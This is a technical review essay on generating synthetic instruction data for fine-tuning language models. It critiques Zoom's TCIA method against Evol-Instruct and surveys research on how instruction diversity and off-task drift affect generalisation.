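Ma and colleagues measured diversity and relevance over three hops for two generation methods, then fine-tuned models on the resulting data. One method was Evol-Instruct, which repeatedly rewrites an instruction's text, and the other was their own, Task-Centric Instruction Augmentation (TCIA). TCIA's instructions stayed more varied and more relevant, and the model trained on them did better on Zoom's own tasks. The model trained on Evol-Instruct's repetitive, drifting data still easily beat one trained on a single instruction, and it had the highest average of the three models on public benchmarks.

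TCIA is designed for companies that need a model for a few particular jobs, such as summarising meetings, rather than a general assistant. The paper calls it the first task-centric method of its kind, although Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had published "Task-Centred Instruction Evolution" seven months earlier, in *TaCIE*.

### How TCIA expands an instruction

TCIA splits an instruction into parts, edits its list of constraints, and then writes a new instruction from the edited list.

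A language model splits each instruction into a task type (summarisation or translation, for example), a base query, which is the core request without any requirements, and constraints. In one of the paper's examples, the base query is to write a travel advert for the Adirondack mountains, and the three constraints are to cover activities and scenery, be concise, and stay under 200 words.

The researchers split up the instructions in Tulu 3, a large public training set, the same way. This gave them a database of constraints sorted into 9,728 task types. Mathematics dominates the database, with 144,244 queries under "mathematical problem solving" and 6,153 under "text and document generation".

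To expand a new instruction, the program finds the most similar task type in the database and makes ten edits of each of three kinds:

- add a random constraint from the similar task type;
- remove a random constraint; or
- replace a random constraint with the most similar one from that task type.

The program adds each edited set of constraints to a queue, then edits the queued sets in turn. The search is breadth-first, so it edits every set one step from the original before any set two steps away. It stops when the queue reaches 2,700 sets, and the program draws 2,000 at random from everything it has produced.

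Each round of edits removes one set from the queue and adds 30. If the program keeps duplicates, it reaches the limit after 94 rounds. By then it has produced 30 sets one edit from the original, 900 two edits away and 1,890 three edits away, so no instruction is more than three edits from the original.

The base query never changes, so an instruction to summarise a meeting can't turn into an instruction to plan one. Additions and removals of constraints are equally common, so the average number stays about the same, whereas in Evol-Instruct constraints accumulate.

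In Zoom's example, the starting prompt asks for a summary of a meeting transcript and has five constraints. One requires a one-paragraph executive summary followed by a section called "Assignments". The program replaces that constraint with one requiring an executive summary, a detailed summary and a list of follow-ups, and leaves the other four unchanged.

A model then turns the query and constraints back into ordinary text. A second prompt checks that every constraint is there, and a third repairs the text if one is missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates each finished instruction from 1 to 5 for validity and for self-consistency, and the program discards those with low scores.

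The validity check does little to prevent drift. It scores how relevant each part of the instruction is to the instruction's main goal, but its prompt includes neither the original instruction nor a description of the target task. A coherent instruction for a different task could therefore score 5. If TCIA stays on task, it is probably because the base query is fixed and the new constraints come from similar tasks.

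### Diversity and relevance over three hops

The researchers applied both methods to four of Zoom's internal tasks, labeled A to D, with one starting prompt per task. The diversity scores are cosine distances between pairs of instructions.

| | TCIA | Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean diversity, hop 1 | about 0.85 | about 0.79 |
| Mean diversity, hop 3 | about 0.80 | below 0.65 on tasks B and D |
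| On-task ratio, hop 1 | near 100% | about 80% |
| On-task ratio, hop 2 | near 100% | about 60% |
| On-task ratio, hop 3 | near 100% | below 60% on average, 40% on task C |

Zoom doesn't disclose its internal prompts, so the paper illustrates the results with a similar meeting-summary prompt written by GPT-4.1. The paper lists six constraints that Evol-Instruct added over the three hops. Five require key metrics or performance indicators in slightly different words, and the sixth requires potential risks. The starting prompt limits the output to a summary and a list of assignments, so a "Key Metrics" section is off task as well as repetitive.

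Some of TCIA's own examples don't fit the starting prompt either. One requires at least two quotations from "the interviewee", and another requires a focus on data engineering and analyst roles. The starting prompt mentions neither an interview nor those roles, and most meetings would involve neither, so these constraints look like drift too. A request for the important figures from a meeting is arguably more useful to a real user than either constraint.

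A few examples can't show how common such constraints are, but they make the ratio of nearly 100% hard to interpret. The paper doesn't say whether a person or a model judged the instructions, or what counted as on task. It is also unclear whether Evol-Instruct's output went through the same validity check. If only TCIA's output did, some of the difference may come from that check.

A single prompt could also explain much of Evol-Instruct's decline. In *WizardLM*, the prompt that replaces an instruction with a new one was used one time in six. At that rate, 83% of instructions would not have received it after one hop, 69% after two and 58% after three. Zoom reports on-task ratios of about 80%, about 60% and below 60% for those hops.

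If Zoom's version kept that prompt, and most of the new instructions counted as off task, a developer could prevent much of the drift by deleting the prompt. The "Key Metrics" constraints would still be a problem, since they look like additions to the original task.

The diversity scores are surprisingly high. A mean of 0.85 implies an average cosine similarity of 0.15, even though all of a task's TCIA instructions share the same base query. In *Cosine distance changing with new embedding models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested the embedding model that Zoom used and found a similarity of 0.56 between "Ronald Reagan" and "George Bush", and 0.04 between flower arranging and US presidents. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) used a smaller model from the same family and found average similarities of 0.64 to 0.76 between research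 hypotheses about the same paper.

One possible explanation is that the researchers embedded only the constraints, not the whole instructions. The comparison between the two methods could still be sound if they treated both the same way, but other developers shouldn't use 0.8 as a target for their own data.

### Training on the two datasets

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of data:

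- fixed-instruction data, which used the starting prompt for every example of a task;
- Evol-Instruct data, with 2,000 instructions per task that all descended from the same starting prompt; and
- TCIA data, also with 2,000 instructions per task.

The study combined each generated instruction with five inputs, such as meeting transcripts, to make 10,000 examples per task. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote candidate responses. GPT-4.1 then scored them, and the program kept the best one. The study also trained all three models on Tulu 3 data with the same settings.

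This comparison is much fairer than one between published models, which usually differ in base model, amount of data and source of responses as well as in their instructions.

#### New constraints

In the first test, the models had to do task A with one new constraint at a time. The scores show how often the output met the constraint, regardless of the content's quality.

| Constraint | Fixed instruction | Evol-Instruct | TCIA |
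|---|---|---|---|
| Use a numbered list | 0.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Use no more than five bullet points | 29.4% | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| Sort the output by entity | 42.6% | 64.9% | 82.7% |
| Average | 24.0% | 74.8% | 89.8% |

The model trained on a fixed instruction never produced a numbered list, and it violated the other two constraints more often than it followed them. Evol-Instruct's data gave about 77% of the average improvement that TCIA's did. The two methods were nearly equal on numbered lists, but TCIA did much better on the other two constraints.

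Training on a single instruction can make a model less sensitive to how that instruction is worded. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models on one instruction for judging search results and tested them on paraphrases of it. After training, performance varied about 54% to 71% less between paraphrases in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but that variation did not clearly change in the 8-billion-parameter model. All the paraphrases asked for the same two labels, whereas Zoom's new constraints changed the required output. A model may therefore handle new wording well and still keep producing the format it learned in training.

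Ma and colleagues describe the three constraints as unseen in training but don't explain how they checked. TCIA takes its constraints from Tulu 3, and all three models trained on Tulu 3 data, which may well include similar requirements.

#### Zoom's own tasks

The main test used the four internal tasks, which involve summarising meetings and extracting information from them. The researchers scored some tasks by comparing the output with reference answers based on a majority vote of three or four human annotations, and used a language model to judge the rest. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged three runs.

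The paper gives TCIA's gains over the other two methods. The middle column below is the difference between those gains.

| Task | TCIA over fixed instruction | Evol-Instruct over fixed instruction | TCIA over Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| B | 10.9 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| C | 8.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| D | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

The abstract and main text report an average gain of 8.7% over the fixed instruction, but the four gains average 7.8. Weighting could explain the difference, though the paper doesn't mention any.

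In another passage, the three fine-tuned models beat Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama by 1.8 to 7.9 on average, and a Tulu 3 model by 5.5 to 11.6. If the fixed-instruction model is at the bottom of both ranges and the TCIA model at the top, this implies a third figure for the gap between them of only 6.1.

Training on Evol-Instruct's data produced about half to two-thirds as much improvement over the fixed instruction as training on TCIA's data, depending on which average is right. This makes sense if Evol-Instruct's dataset still contained many useful instructions. Even with an on-task ratio of 60%, 1,200 of its 2,000 instructions would fit the task, while the fixed-instruction data had only one instruction.

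The TCIA model also beat GPT-4o by an average of 2.7. This is plausible because GPT-4o wrote some of the candidate training responses and the program kept the best of several. The model judge may also have favoured some of the same qualities as GPT-4.1, which chose the training responses. That could exaggerate the lead over GPT-4o but wouldn't favour TCIA over the other two fine-tuned models, since GPT-4.1 chose their responses as well.

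#### Public benchmarks

The public benchmarks tested whether training for narrow tasks had damaged the models' general abilities. The last column shows results for a public model that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from the same base model on Tulu 3 data.

| Benchmark | Fixed instruction | Evol-Instruct | TCIA | Tulu 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 67.84 | 72.46 | 68.95 | 72.80 |
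| InfoBench (following detailed instructions) | 79.91 | 79.54 | 81.26 | 80.28 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 27.47 | 32.23 | 29.49 | 29.85 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 41.68 | 41.39 | 41.98 | 42.44 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 33.98 | 34.33 | 34.99 | 34.57 |
| Average | 50.17 | 51.99 | 51.33 | 51.99 |

TCIA beat the fixed instruction on all five benchmarks, and its average was 0.66 below the Tulu 3 model's. This supports the paper's conclusion that specialising the model did little harm to its general performance.

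The text overstates the results in other ways, however. It says TCIA gained 2.0 points over Evol-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, but the table shows 0.66. TCIA's gain over the fixed instruction on GPQA was 2.02, so the researchers may have mixed up two comparisons. They also write that TCIA matched or exceeded the Tulu 3 model on almost all the benchmarks, but it did so on two of five.

Evol-Instruct's average was 0.66 higher than TCIA's, and it led by 3.5 points on IFEval. The IFEval lead is surprising because that benchmark tests whether a model follows requirements such as length limits, and TCIA did better at that kind of skill on task A. Perhaps the instructions that drifted away from meeting summaries still gave the model useful practice at following requirements as a general assistant. But the table gives no margins of error, and the difference in averages is too small to support a firm conclusion.

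### Separating the effects of repetition and drift

The comparison between the fixed instruction and TCIA comes closest to isolating the effect of variety. The fixed-instruction data was entirely on task by definition, and the TCIA data was almost entirely on task according to Zoom. The large gap between their results suggests that having 2,000 relevant instructions is much better than having one. But a generated dataset is unlikely to collapse to a single instruction, so a developer can't use this comparison to estimate how much a partial loss of variety would hurt performance.

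Evol-Instruct's data was more varied but less relevant than the fixed instruction's data, and the model trained on it did better on all four tasks. At these levels, the benefit of extra variety evidently outweighed the harm from drift.

Neither comparison explains why TCIA beat Evol-Instruct. Its data was both more varied and more relevant, so the average gap of 3.2 points could come from either difference or from both. TCIA also used a database of constraints from Tulu 3, while Evol-Instruct relied on constraints the generator came up with itself. The researchers didn't test TCIA without the database or give Evol-Instruct access to it.

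The results for individual tasks don't show whether drift or repetition did more damage, because the comparison between tasks C and D depends on how one measures the loss. Evol-Instruct drifted most on task C, where TCIA's lead was largest (4.0 points). Diversity fell below 0.65 on tasks B and D, and TCIA's lead was smallest on D (1.9 points). Measured in points, these results might suggest that drift did more damage. But TCIA gained only 3.1 points over the fixed instruction on task D, and Evol-Instruct missed out on 61% of that gain, compared with 49% on task C.

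Zoom's version of Evol-Instruct also started from one prompt per task, whereas the original started from about 52,000 different instructions. A company with a narrow task could realistically need to grow 2,000 instructions from one prompt, but the resulting dataset may lose much more diversity than the original did.

Researchers outside Zoom can't repeat the main test because the tasks and data are private. The study also used only one base model. Zhu and colleagues repeated their diversity experiments with three base models and found similar patterns in each, which is mildly reassuring. But those models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't measure the effects of drift.

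### A design that could separate them

A better experiment would vary relevance and diversity independently. For example, researchers could build four datasets of 2,000 instructions each, two with an on-task ratio of 100% and two with 60%. At each ratio, one dataset would have varied on-task instructions and the other repetitive ones. Researchers could then measure the effect of drift by comparing models trained on equally varied datasets, and the effect of repetition by comparing models trained on datasets with the same on-task ratio. They could also test whether drift does more harm when the remaining instructions are repetitive.

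Each drifted dataset would have only 1,200 on-task instructions. Training on just those 1,200 would show whether the 800 off-task instructions harm the model or simply add nothing. A developer needs to know this before paying for a filter.

Existing studies of data selection have tried parts of this design. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) sorted training examples into ten groups by their distance from examples of the target task and trained a model on 500 from each group. They measured distance using several representations of the examples, but only distances based on gradients consistently predicted the model's loss on the target examples. With ordinary embeddings, the group farthest from the target sometimes gave the lowest loss. A study of drift should therefore not rely on embedding distance alone to decide which instructions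 are on task.

Other experiments compared selected examples with random samples of the same size and repeated the training with different random seeds. Random samples often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially with larger training sets. Without the random baseline, a researcher could mistake the benefit of more training for the benefit of relevant data.

Li and colleagues did the other half, varying diversity while keeping the dataset at 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, provide a way to combine the two. They choose a set *S* of fixed size that scores highly on

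$$f(S)=\sum_{x\in S}\mathrm{Rel}(x)-\lambda\sum_{x\ne x'}w(x,x').$$

$\mathrm{Rel}(x)$ is the relevance of example *x* to the target task, and $w(x,x')$ is the similarity between two selected examples. Both are computed from gradients. A higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on avoiding repetition.

Changing $\lambda$ alone wouldn't isolate the effect of diversity, because a stronger penalty on similarity will often make the program choose less relevant examples. Researchers could avoid this by varying $\lambda$ only within a group of similarly relevant examples.

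Another approach is to remove one safeguard and keep everything else the same. *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering* (2026), a study of speech models, did this with a drift filter, and a later section covers its results. The filter may also change the data's diversity, so researchers would need to measure that with and without it.

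Whatever the method, the datasets should have instructions of similar length and difficulty, the same inputs, and responses from the same models. People should check a sample of the on-task judgements. The experiment would also need enough training runs. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, three runs per dataset would give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 1.2 points. That would probably be enough to detect a gap of 3.2 points, but not the 1.6 points each failure would contribute if they were equally responsible.

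## Do models generalise better from a wider range of instructions?

Models usually generalise better from a wider range of instructions, but the benefit depends on what kind of variety the developer adds and how users' requests will differ from the training data. Requests can differ in at least three ways. If the training set contains "Turn this recipe into a shopping list", a user might phrase the same request differently ("What do I need to buy for this?"), add a new constraint, such as sorting the list by price, or ask for a new task, such as listing the kitchen equipment. A model can handle one of these changes and fail at another, and few studies test them separately.

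### String rewriting

The cleanest evidence comes from an artificial task. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models to follow find-and-replace rules. They extended the work later that year in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *Only-IF*. (Verbalized Sampling is by a different Zhang.)

Each example gives the model a rule and a string, and the model has to replace only the first match. With the rule "iss → art", the correct output for "mississippi" is "martissippi".

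The model was a six-layer version of GPT-2, trained from scratch so that it had no earlier knowledge of the task. The researchers fixed the training set at a million examples and varied how they divided it between *I* rules and *S* strings per rule:

$$I\times S=1{,}000{,}000.$$

Each training set had one million examples, so a set with 100 rules had 10,000 examples of each rule, and a set with 10,000 rules had 100 of each. The test used 100,000 examples whose rules had not appeared in training.

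Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when they saw each rule only a handful of times. Accuracy jumped at around 400 rules.

A likely explanation is that a model with few rules to learn can memorise what to do for each one. With thousands of rules, memorising becomes harder than learning to read a rule and apply it.

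In a second version, 10% to 50% of the rules had no match in the string, and the model had to return the string unchanged. Models again needed about 400 rules. With fewer, they returned every string unchanged, which was right only for the unmatched cases. A model that had not learned to rewrite anything would therefore score 50% on a test where half the cases had no match.

The threshold also depends on the strings. In another experiment, the researchers varied how many times the text to be replaced occurred in each training string, then tested the models on strings where it occurred 1 to 20 times.

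| Occurrences in training strings | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 84% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 73% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 94% | 94% | 62% | 0% |

Using 500 rules with varied strings gave better results than using 1,000 rules with most of the uniform strings. A developer who writes many instructions but pairs them all with similar inputs may lose much of the benefit.

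### Many similar rules aren't enough

Training on many rules didn't help much if they were all of one kind. Zhang and colleagues built three restricted families of rules, with strings made of repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated patterns ("abcabc") or mirrored patterns ("abccbaabc"). They trained models on rules with many repetitions and tested them on rules with fewer.

Models trained on one family handled new rules with the same number of repetitions but scored zero on rules with fewer repetitions. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns didn't help. Models trained on all three families generalised, including to rules with no pattern, provided there were enough rules. They failed with 500 rules but reached high accuracy with 5,000.

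This is the closest the string experiments come to diversity collapse. A generated dataset can contain 5,000 different instructions that all belong to one family, and counting distinct instructions wouldn't reveal the problem.

Collapsed datasets are also uneven, with a few very common requests and many rare ones. To test the effect of this unevenness, the researchers kept the total at a million examples but gave some rules far more of them than others. Models trained on 10,000 or more rules remained accurate. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once the distribution became uneven enough.

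The researchers suggest that the model learns little from rules with less than 0.1% of the examples, so fewer than 500 rules are useful. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model still generalises when 10,000 rules share the examples equally and each has only 0.01% of them. Perhaps the very common rules are the problem, because a model can do well in training by memorising them.

### What string rewriting can show about pretrained models

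The string experiments show that, other things being equal, the breadth of instructions can matter more than the number of examples per instruction. They can't show how many instructions a real assistant needs, because a pretrained model already knows a good deal about language and tasks, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge their set-up leaves out. So 400 instructions isn't a sensible target for a natural-language dataset.

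Two other features of this setup make variety look better than it might in practice. A program computes the correct output for every rule, so the training answers are right even for unusual rules, whereas a model might write worse responses to unusual instructions. Every rule is also on task, so adding variety can't cause drift.

The "unseen tasks" in the first paper's title are also quite similar to the training tasks. Each new rule uses different letters, but the operation is always find and replace. This is like testing whether a model that can replace "cat" with "dog" can also replace "sun" with "moon".

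The researchers also ran two tests on pretrained models. In one, they trained Llama-2-7B on 40,000 sentences to replace a word and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters, so that "cat" with a shift of one becomes "dbu". With few distinct instructions, the model again learned only to leave sentences alone when they didn't contain the word to be replaced. With more instructions, it learned the full operation. At 9,000 instructions, discarding half the data harmed performance only when it was done unevenly.

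The other test, in *Only-IF*, used algebra. Mistral-7B received an identity such as $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$ and had to apply it inside a longer expression. In $(2x+5)^2-(3y-6)^2$, for example, it had to match *a* to $2x+5$ and *b* to $3y-6$. Every model was trained on 50,000 examples, so those trained on more identities had fewer examples of each, but they did better on new identities. Generalising to new identities is harder than generalising to new letters in a string, but the task is still to apply the identity in the prompt.

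### From strings to code

The code experiments tested whether a specialised model benefits from instructions outside its speciality. Zhang and colleagues started with 20,000 programming examples from OSS-Instruct, a generated dataset, and replaced some of them with general instructions from Alpaca. They fine-tuned two code models on each mixture. The table shows the average share of problems solved on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP and on stricter versions of both.

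| General examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 3,000 | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| 4,000 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 5,000 | 64.5% | 66.9% |

Both models did best with 10% general instructions. The paper reports identical scores for the two models on all four tests for 4,000, which is probably a copying error.

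The gain is less certain than it looks in the table. With 2,000 general examples, DeepSeek-Coder improved by 6.1 points on HumanEval but lost 0.3 points on MBPP. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the improvement is ten more problems solved, and the researchers give no margins of error.

These results are also relevant to drift, because most of Alpaca is off task for a code model. A dataset that was 10% off task produced better code models than one that was entirely on task, and with DeepSeek-Coder even 25% did no overall harm. But Alpaca's instructions are mostly sensible requests, so these experiments didn't test the kind of drift that produces requirements no user would want.

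Adding reasoning problems as a third source gave mixed results. CodeQwen's score rose from 68.1% to 68.5% when they replaced half of the 2,000 general examples, but fell from 67.9% to 67.1% when they replaced half of the 3,000.

*Only-IF* also points out that a varied set of 20,000 examples beat a set of 75,000 programming examples, which scored 66.4%, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. According to the earlier paper, the larger runs updated all of the model's weights, while the smaller ones trained only a small set of added weights.

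For general assistants, Zhang and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on 20,000 mathematics, coding and logic problems. It scored 39.1 on average across a range of benchmarks. Doubling the number of problems raised the score to 41.0. Replacing half of the original 20,000 problems with varied general instructions from the OpenOrca dataset raised it to 44.9.

Much of that gain came from IFEval, the test of checkable requirements, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. The average of the other benchmarks rose only from 47.3 to 49.0. Mathematics and coding problems seldom contain such requirements, so the general instructions probably helped by supplying them. The source of the extra variety also mattered. In a set of 60,000 problems, replacing a third with instructions from Alpaca lowered the average of the other benchmarks from 50.4 to 47.9.

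### Varied instructions or varied responses?

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of variety in ordinary instruction data. They collected 117,000 prompts, some written by people and some by models, and had one Llama model rewrite all the responses. They built series of equally large datasets from this pool, usually seven per series, ranging from the least to the most varied they could select.

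They defined variety in three ways: the number of topics, the number of tags describing a text's subject or request (such as "Spelling and Grammar Check"), and the number of different tokens that are moderately common. They applied each definition separately to the instructions and the responses. A model then scored the answers of each fine-tuned Llama-2-7B against those of a baseline model, with 50 meaning equally good. The table gives the change in score from the least to the most varied dataset, estimated from a straight line fitted to each series.

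| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Instructions with a wider range of topics and tags helped, but only by a few points. The benefit may shrink as the dataset grows, because a selection of 30,000 examples from a pool of 117,000 can't be as narrow as a selection of 10,000.

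More varied wording in the instructions made the models worse. The researchers suggest that models learn to follow instructions partly from repeated wording. Another possibility is that choosing instructions for their unusual tokens selects odd requests. In either case, paraphrasing instructions with rarer words is a poor way to fix a repetitive dataset.

Varied wording in the responses helped the most. This makes sense because fine-tuning normally trains the model to predict the response, not the instruction. If a generator answers 10,000 different instructions with the same opening and three bullet points, the text the model learns to predict varies much less than the instructions do.

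These results call for caution because the model that judged the answers had also written the training responses, so it may have favoured its own style. However, two other judges gave similar trends on one series, and response variety also improved results on two benchmarks that don't use a model as judge. The relationship disappeared when the researchers counted whole words instead of the model's tokens, which is odd because it should have appeared with both if varied vocabulary were the cause.

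Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, also held dataset size fixed. They drew subsets of 20,000 from about 1.5 million generated instructions and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each. Scores on two general chat benchmarks rose with both coverage and depth. Depth combines how many skills an instruction requires with how hard it is for the base model. The fit was somewhat better for coverage than for depth.

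They measured coverage by plotting the instructions in two dimensions and counting the occupied squares, a poor measure for the reasons given in an earlier section. The result agrees with that of Li and colleagues but adds only modest support. Neither study separates new phrasings from new constraints or new tasks, because general chat benchmarks mix all three.

### New phrasings, new constraints and new tasks

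A few other studies test one kind of generalisation at a time. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested new phrasings in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes. In each training example, the researchers replaced the names of the four moves with random words. The model then did much better when the test used unfamiliar names, and it still played well with the original ones. Since the names kept changing, the model had to read the prompt to learn what each word meant. Training on few rewriting rules and training on fixed move names both seem to let the model succeed while ignoring the instruction.

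New constraints are harder for models to follow. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints that a program can check, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of common ones. But training on a few types can still help with others. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model on five types of constraint, such as length and keywords, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses instead of having the model imitate examples. The model improved on most of the types in IFEval, including some it hadn't trained on, though more on the familiar ones. This fits Zoom's results, where models trained on varied instructions met new constraints far more often than one trained on a single instruction.

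In the original test of instruction tuning, researchers combined 62 datasets, trained models on all but one type of task, and tested them on the type left out (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved on the new tasks, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. The researchers suggested that the small models used all their capacity on the training tasks. Small models have improved a great deal since then, so the same cut-off probably doesn't apply today.

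More recent evidence on new tasks comes from agents. *DIVE* (2026) increased a set of research tasks from 12,000 to 48,000 but kept the same search and browsing tools. The extra data didn't make up for the missing variety, and the gap grew on most benchmarks with different tasks or tools.

*Forge* (2026) reports a smaller effect. After reinforcement learning on ten types of optimisation problem, a model scored 53.6 on other kinds of tasks, compared with 53.0 after training on three types. This difference could easily be chance, though *Forge* calls it striking. The more useful result is that training with about 30% as much data per type did no visible harm.

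### More instructions or more examples of each?

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between new instructions and more responses to existing ones. *When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with about 2,000 questions each in mathematics and physics. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, a filter kept the correct ones, and a smaller model trained on them.

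More answers per question helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 16 to 32 answers raised the smaller model's accuracy in mathematics from 39.8% to 42.4%. The researchers explain this with the same kind of formula that gives the expected number of distinct ideas in a generated dataset, applied to the skills that the answers reveal. If there are many rare skills, accuracy with *r* answers per question is approximately

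$$P(r)=P_\infty-A\,r^{-\alpha},$$

where $P_\infty$ is the highest accuracy that these questions and this answering model can produce, and *A* and $\alpha$ are positive constants. More answers bring the model closer to $P_\infty$ but can't raise it, while new questions can.

To compare the two uses of a budget, the researchers used all of the questions, half of them or a quarter, and adjusted the number of answers per question to keep the total equal. In physics, using all the questions was best at every budget. In mathematics, using all of them made no difference at small budgets and was better at large ones.

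Those extra questions were real, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers instead used a form of Evol-Instruct to generate new questions from the existing ones. The generated questions helped if each had as many answers as the original questions did, but that meant training on more examples in total. When the total number of examples was the same, models did better with more answers to the original questions.

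This result matters to anyone who expands a few seeds, because it suggests that generated variety may be worth less than real variety. The new questions may have covered the same skills as the old ones, drifted away from the kind of question in the test, or had less reliable answers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only questions with a correct answer. A company with one seed instruction is in a different position, because answering the same instruction thousands of times teaches a model nothing about following others.

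Spreading a fixed training budget over too many examples can also hurt performance. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions and fixed the number of training steps at 51,200. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three difficult benchmarks after seeing 51,200 examples once each, but 39% after seeing 1,600 examples 32 times each. Models that saw each example once finished 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes.

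This doesn't mean that a repetitive dataset is better, because this experiment limited training steps and a developer can usually train for longer. With 16 passes through the data in both cases, increasing the number of mathematics examples from 400 to 1,600 raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. A developer with a varied dataset should therefore train on it for several passes before concluding that the variety didn't help.

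More unusual instructions may also get worse responses. In the Self-Instruct audit, GPT-3 wrote valid tasks much more often than acceptable outputs. Bad responses may do less damage than expected, since Kopiczko and colleagues found that solutions with wrong final answers often trained the model as well as correct ones, possibly because they came from harder problems. But that result concerns long reasoning, where much of a failed attempt can still be useful, so it gives little reassurance about a dataset of short factual answers.

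### When variety leaves the target

Generated data can become more varied and still train worse models than real data, as Zhu and colleagues found in their story experiments. They fine-tuned models to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story, and controlled the variety of the generated data by giving GPT-4o between 20 and 10,000 topics. They also tested questions about long documents, where they controlled variety by replacing some of GPT-4o's new questions with paraphrases of others. In both tasks, they measured the fine-tuned model's loss on real examples, so lower is better.

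More variety generally reduced the loss on both tasks, but the generated questions, like the stories, never did as well as real data. With the dataset's size fixed, replacing even 10% of the real examples with generated ones increased the loss, and replacing more increased it further.

A developer with plenty of real data would have little reason to make that replacement. The more realistic test added generated examples to about 2,000 real ones. On the question task, where the generated data resembled the real data, the additions helped the smallest model, with 124 million parameters. They also helped a one-billion-parameter model until generated data made up about 80% of the total, and less varied additions worked better for that model. An eight-billion-parameter model got worse, apparently because it overfitted to questions that were too similar.

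The paper concludes from these results that moderately varied data helps when real data is scarce and the generated data stays close to it. The evidence is fairly weak, since it comes from one task and the benefit depended on model size.

On the story task, adding generated examples gradually made the models worse, even where it made the dataset more varied. This may be because the generated topics included aliens, espionage and a "Demon King", while the real stories are about everyday events. Asking for more topics produced more varied stories, but many were unlike anything in the test. The instruction to complete a story never changed, so a judge that looked only at the instruction would have found no drift.

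Loss on real examples is a strict measure, however, because it rises whenever a model assigns low probability to the words a person wrote. A model could therefore write good endings and still score badly. Loss is the right test for an assistant that has to sound like the real data, but it probably exaggerates the harm for one that only has to be useful.

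## How do narrow and off-task data affect a model's reliability?

Narrow or off-task training data can damage a model in ways that its average benchmark score doesn't show. A model can follow more instructions overall while getting worse at one kind, or write competent stories that mostly repeat one subject, such as lighthouse keepers. It can also pass a test that resembles its training data and misbehave elsewhere. Researchers have measured all of these effects, but few experiments changed only the diversity of the data or only its relevance, so the cause is often unclear.

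### Drifted instructions for a speech model

The clearest measurements of drift come from *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering*, a paper on models that read text aloud in a style the user describes. Developers often have recordings labeled for accent, emotion and speaking style, and use a language model to turn the labels into natural instructions.

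The researchers annotated 800 of these rewrites by hand. Half came from free rewriting, and half from a prompt that fixed the point of view and sentence pattern and required every label to appear in the instruction.

| Kind of drift | Free rewriting | Constrained rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite is a line to speak, not an instruction about how to speak | 18.3% | 7.1% |
| The rewrite speaks as a character | 12.7% | 4.5% |
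| The rewrite changes a label, such as the emotion | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Total | 40.4% | 15.4% |

In the first kind of drift, the labels "sad" and "slow" might become "I can't believe she's gone" instead of "Speak slowly and sadly". The constraints cut every kind of drift by more than half, and the difference in the totals is far too large to be due to chance.

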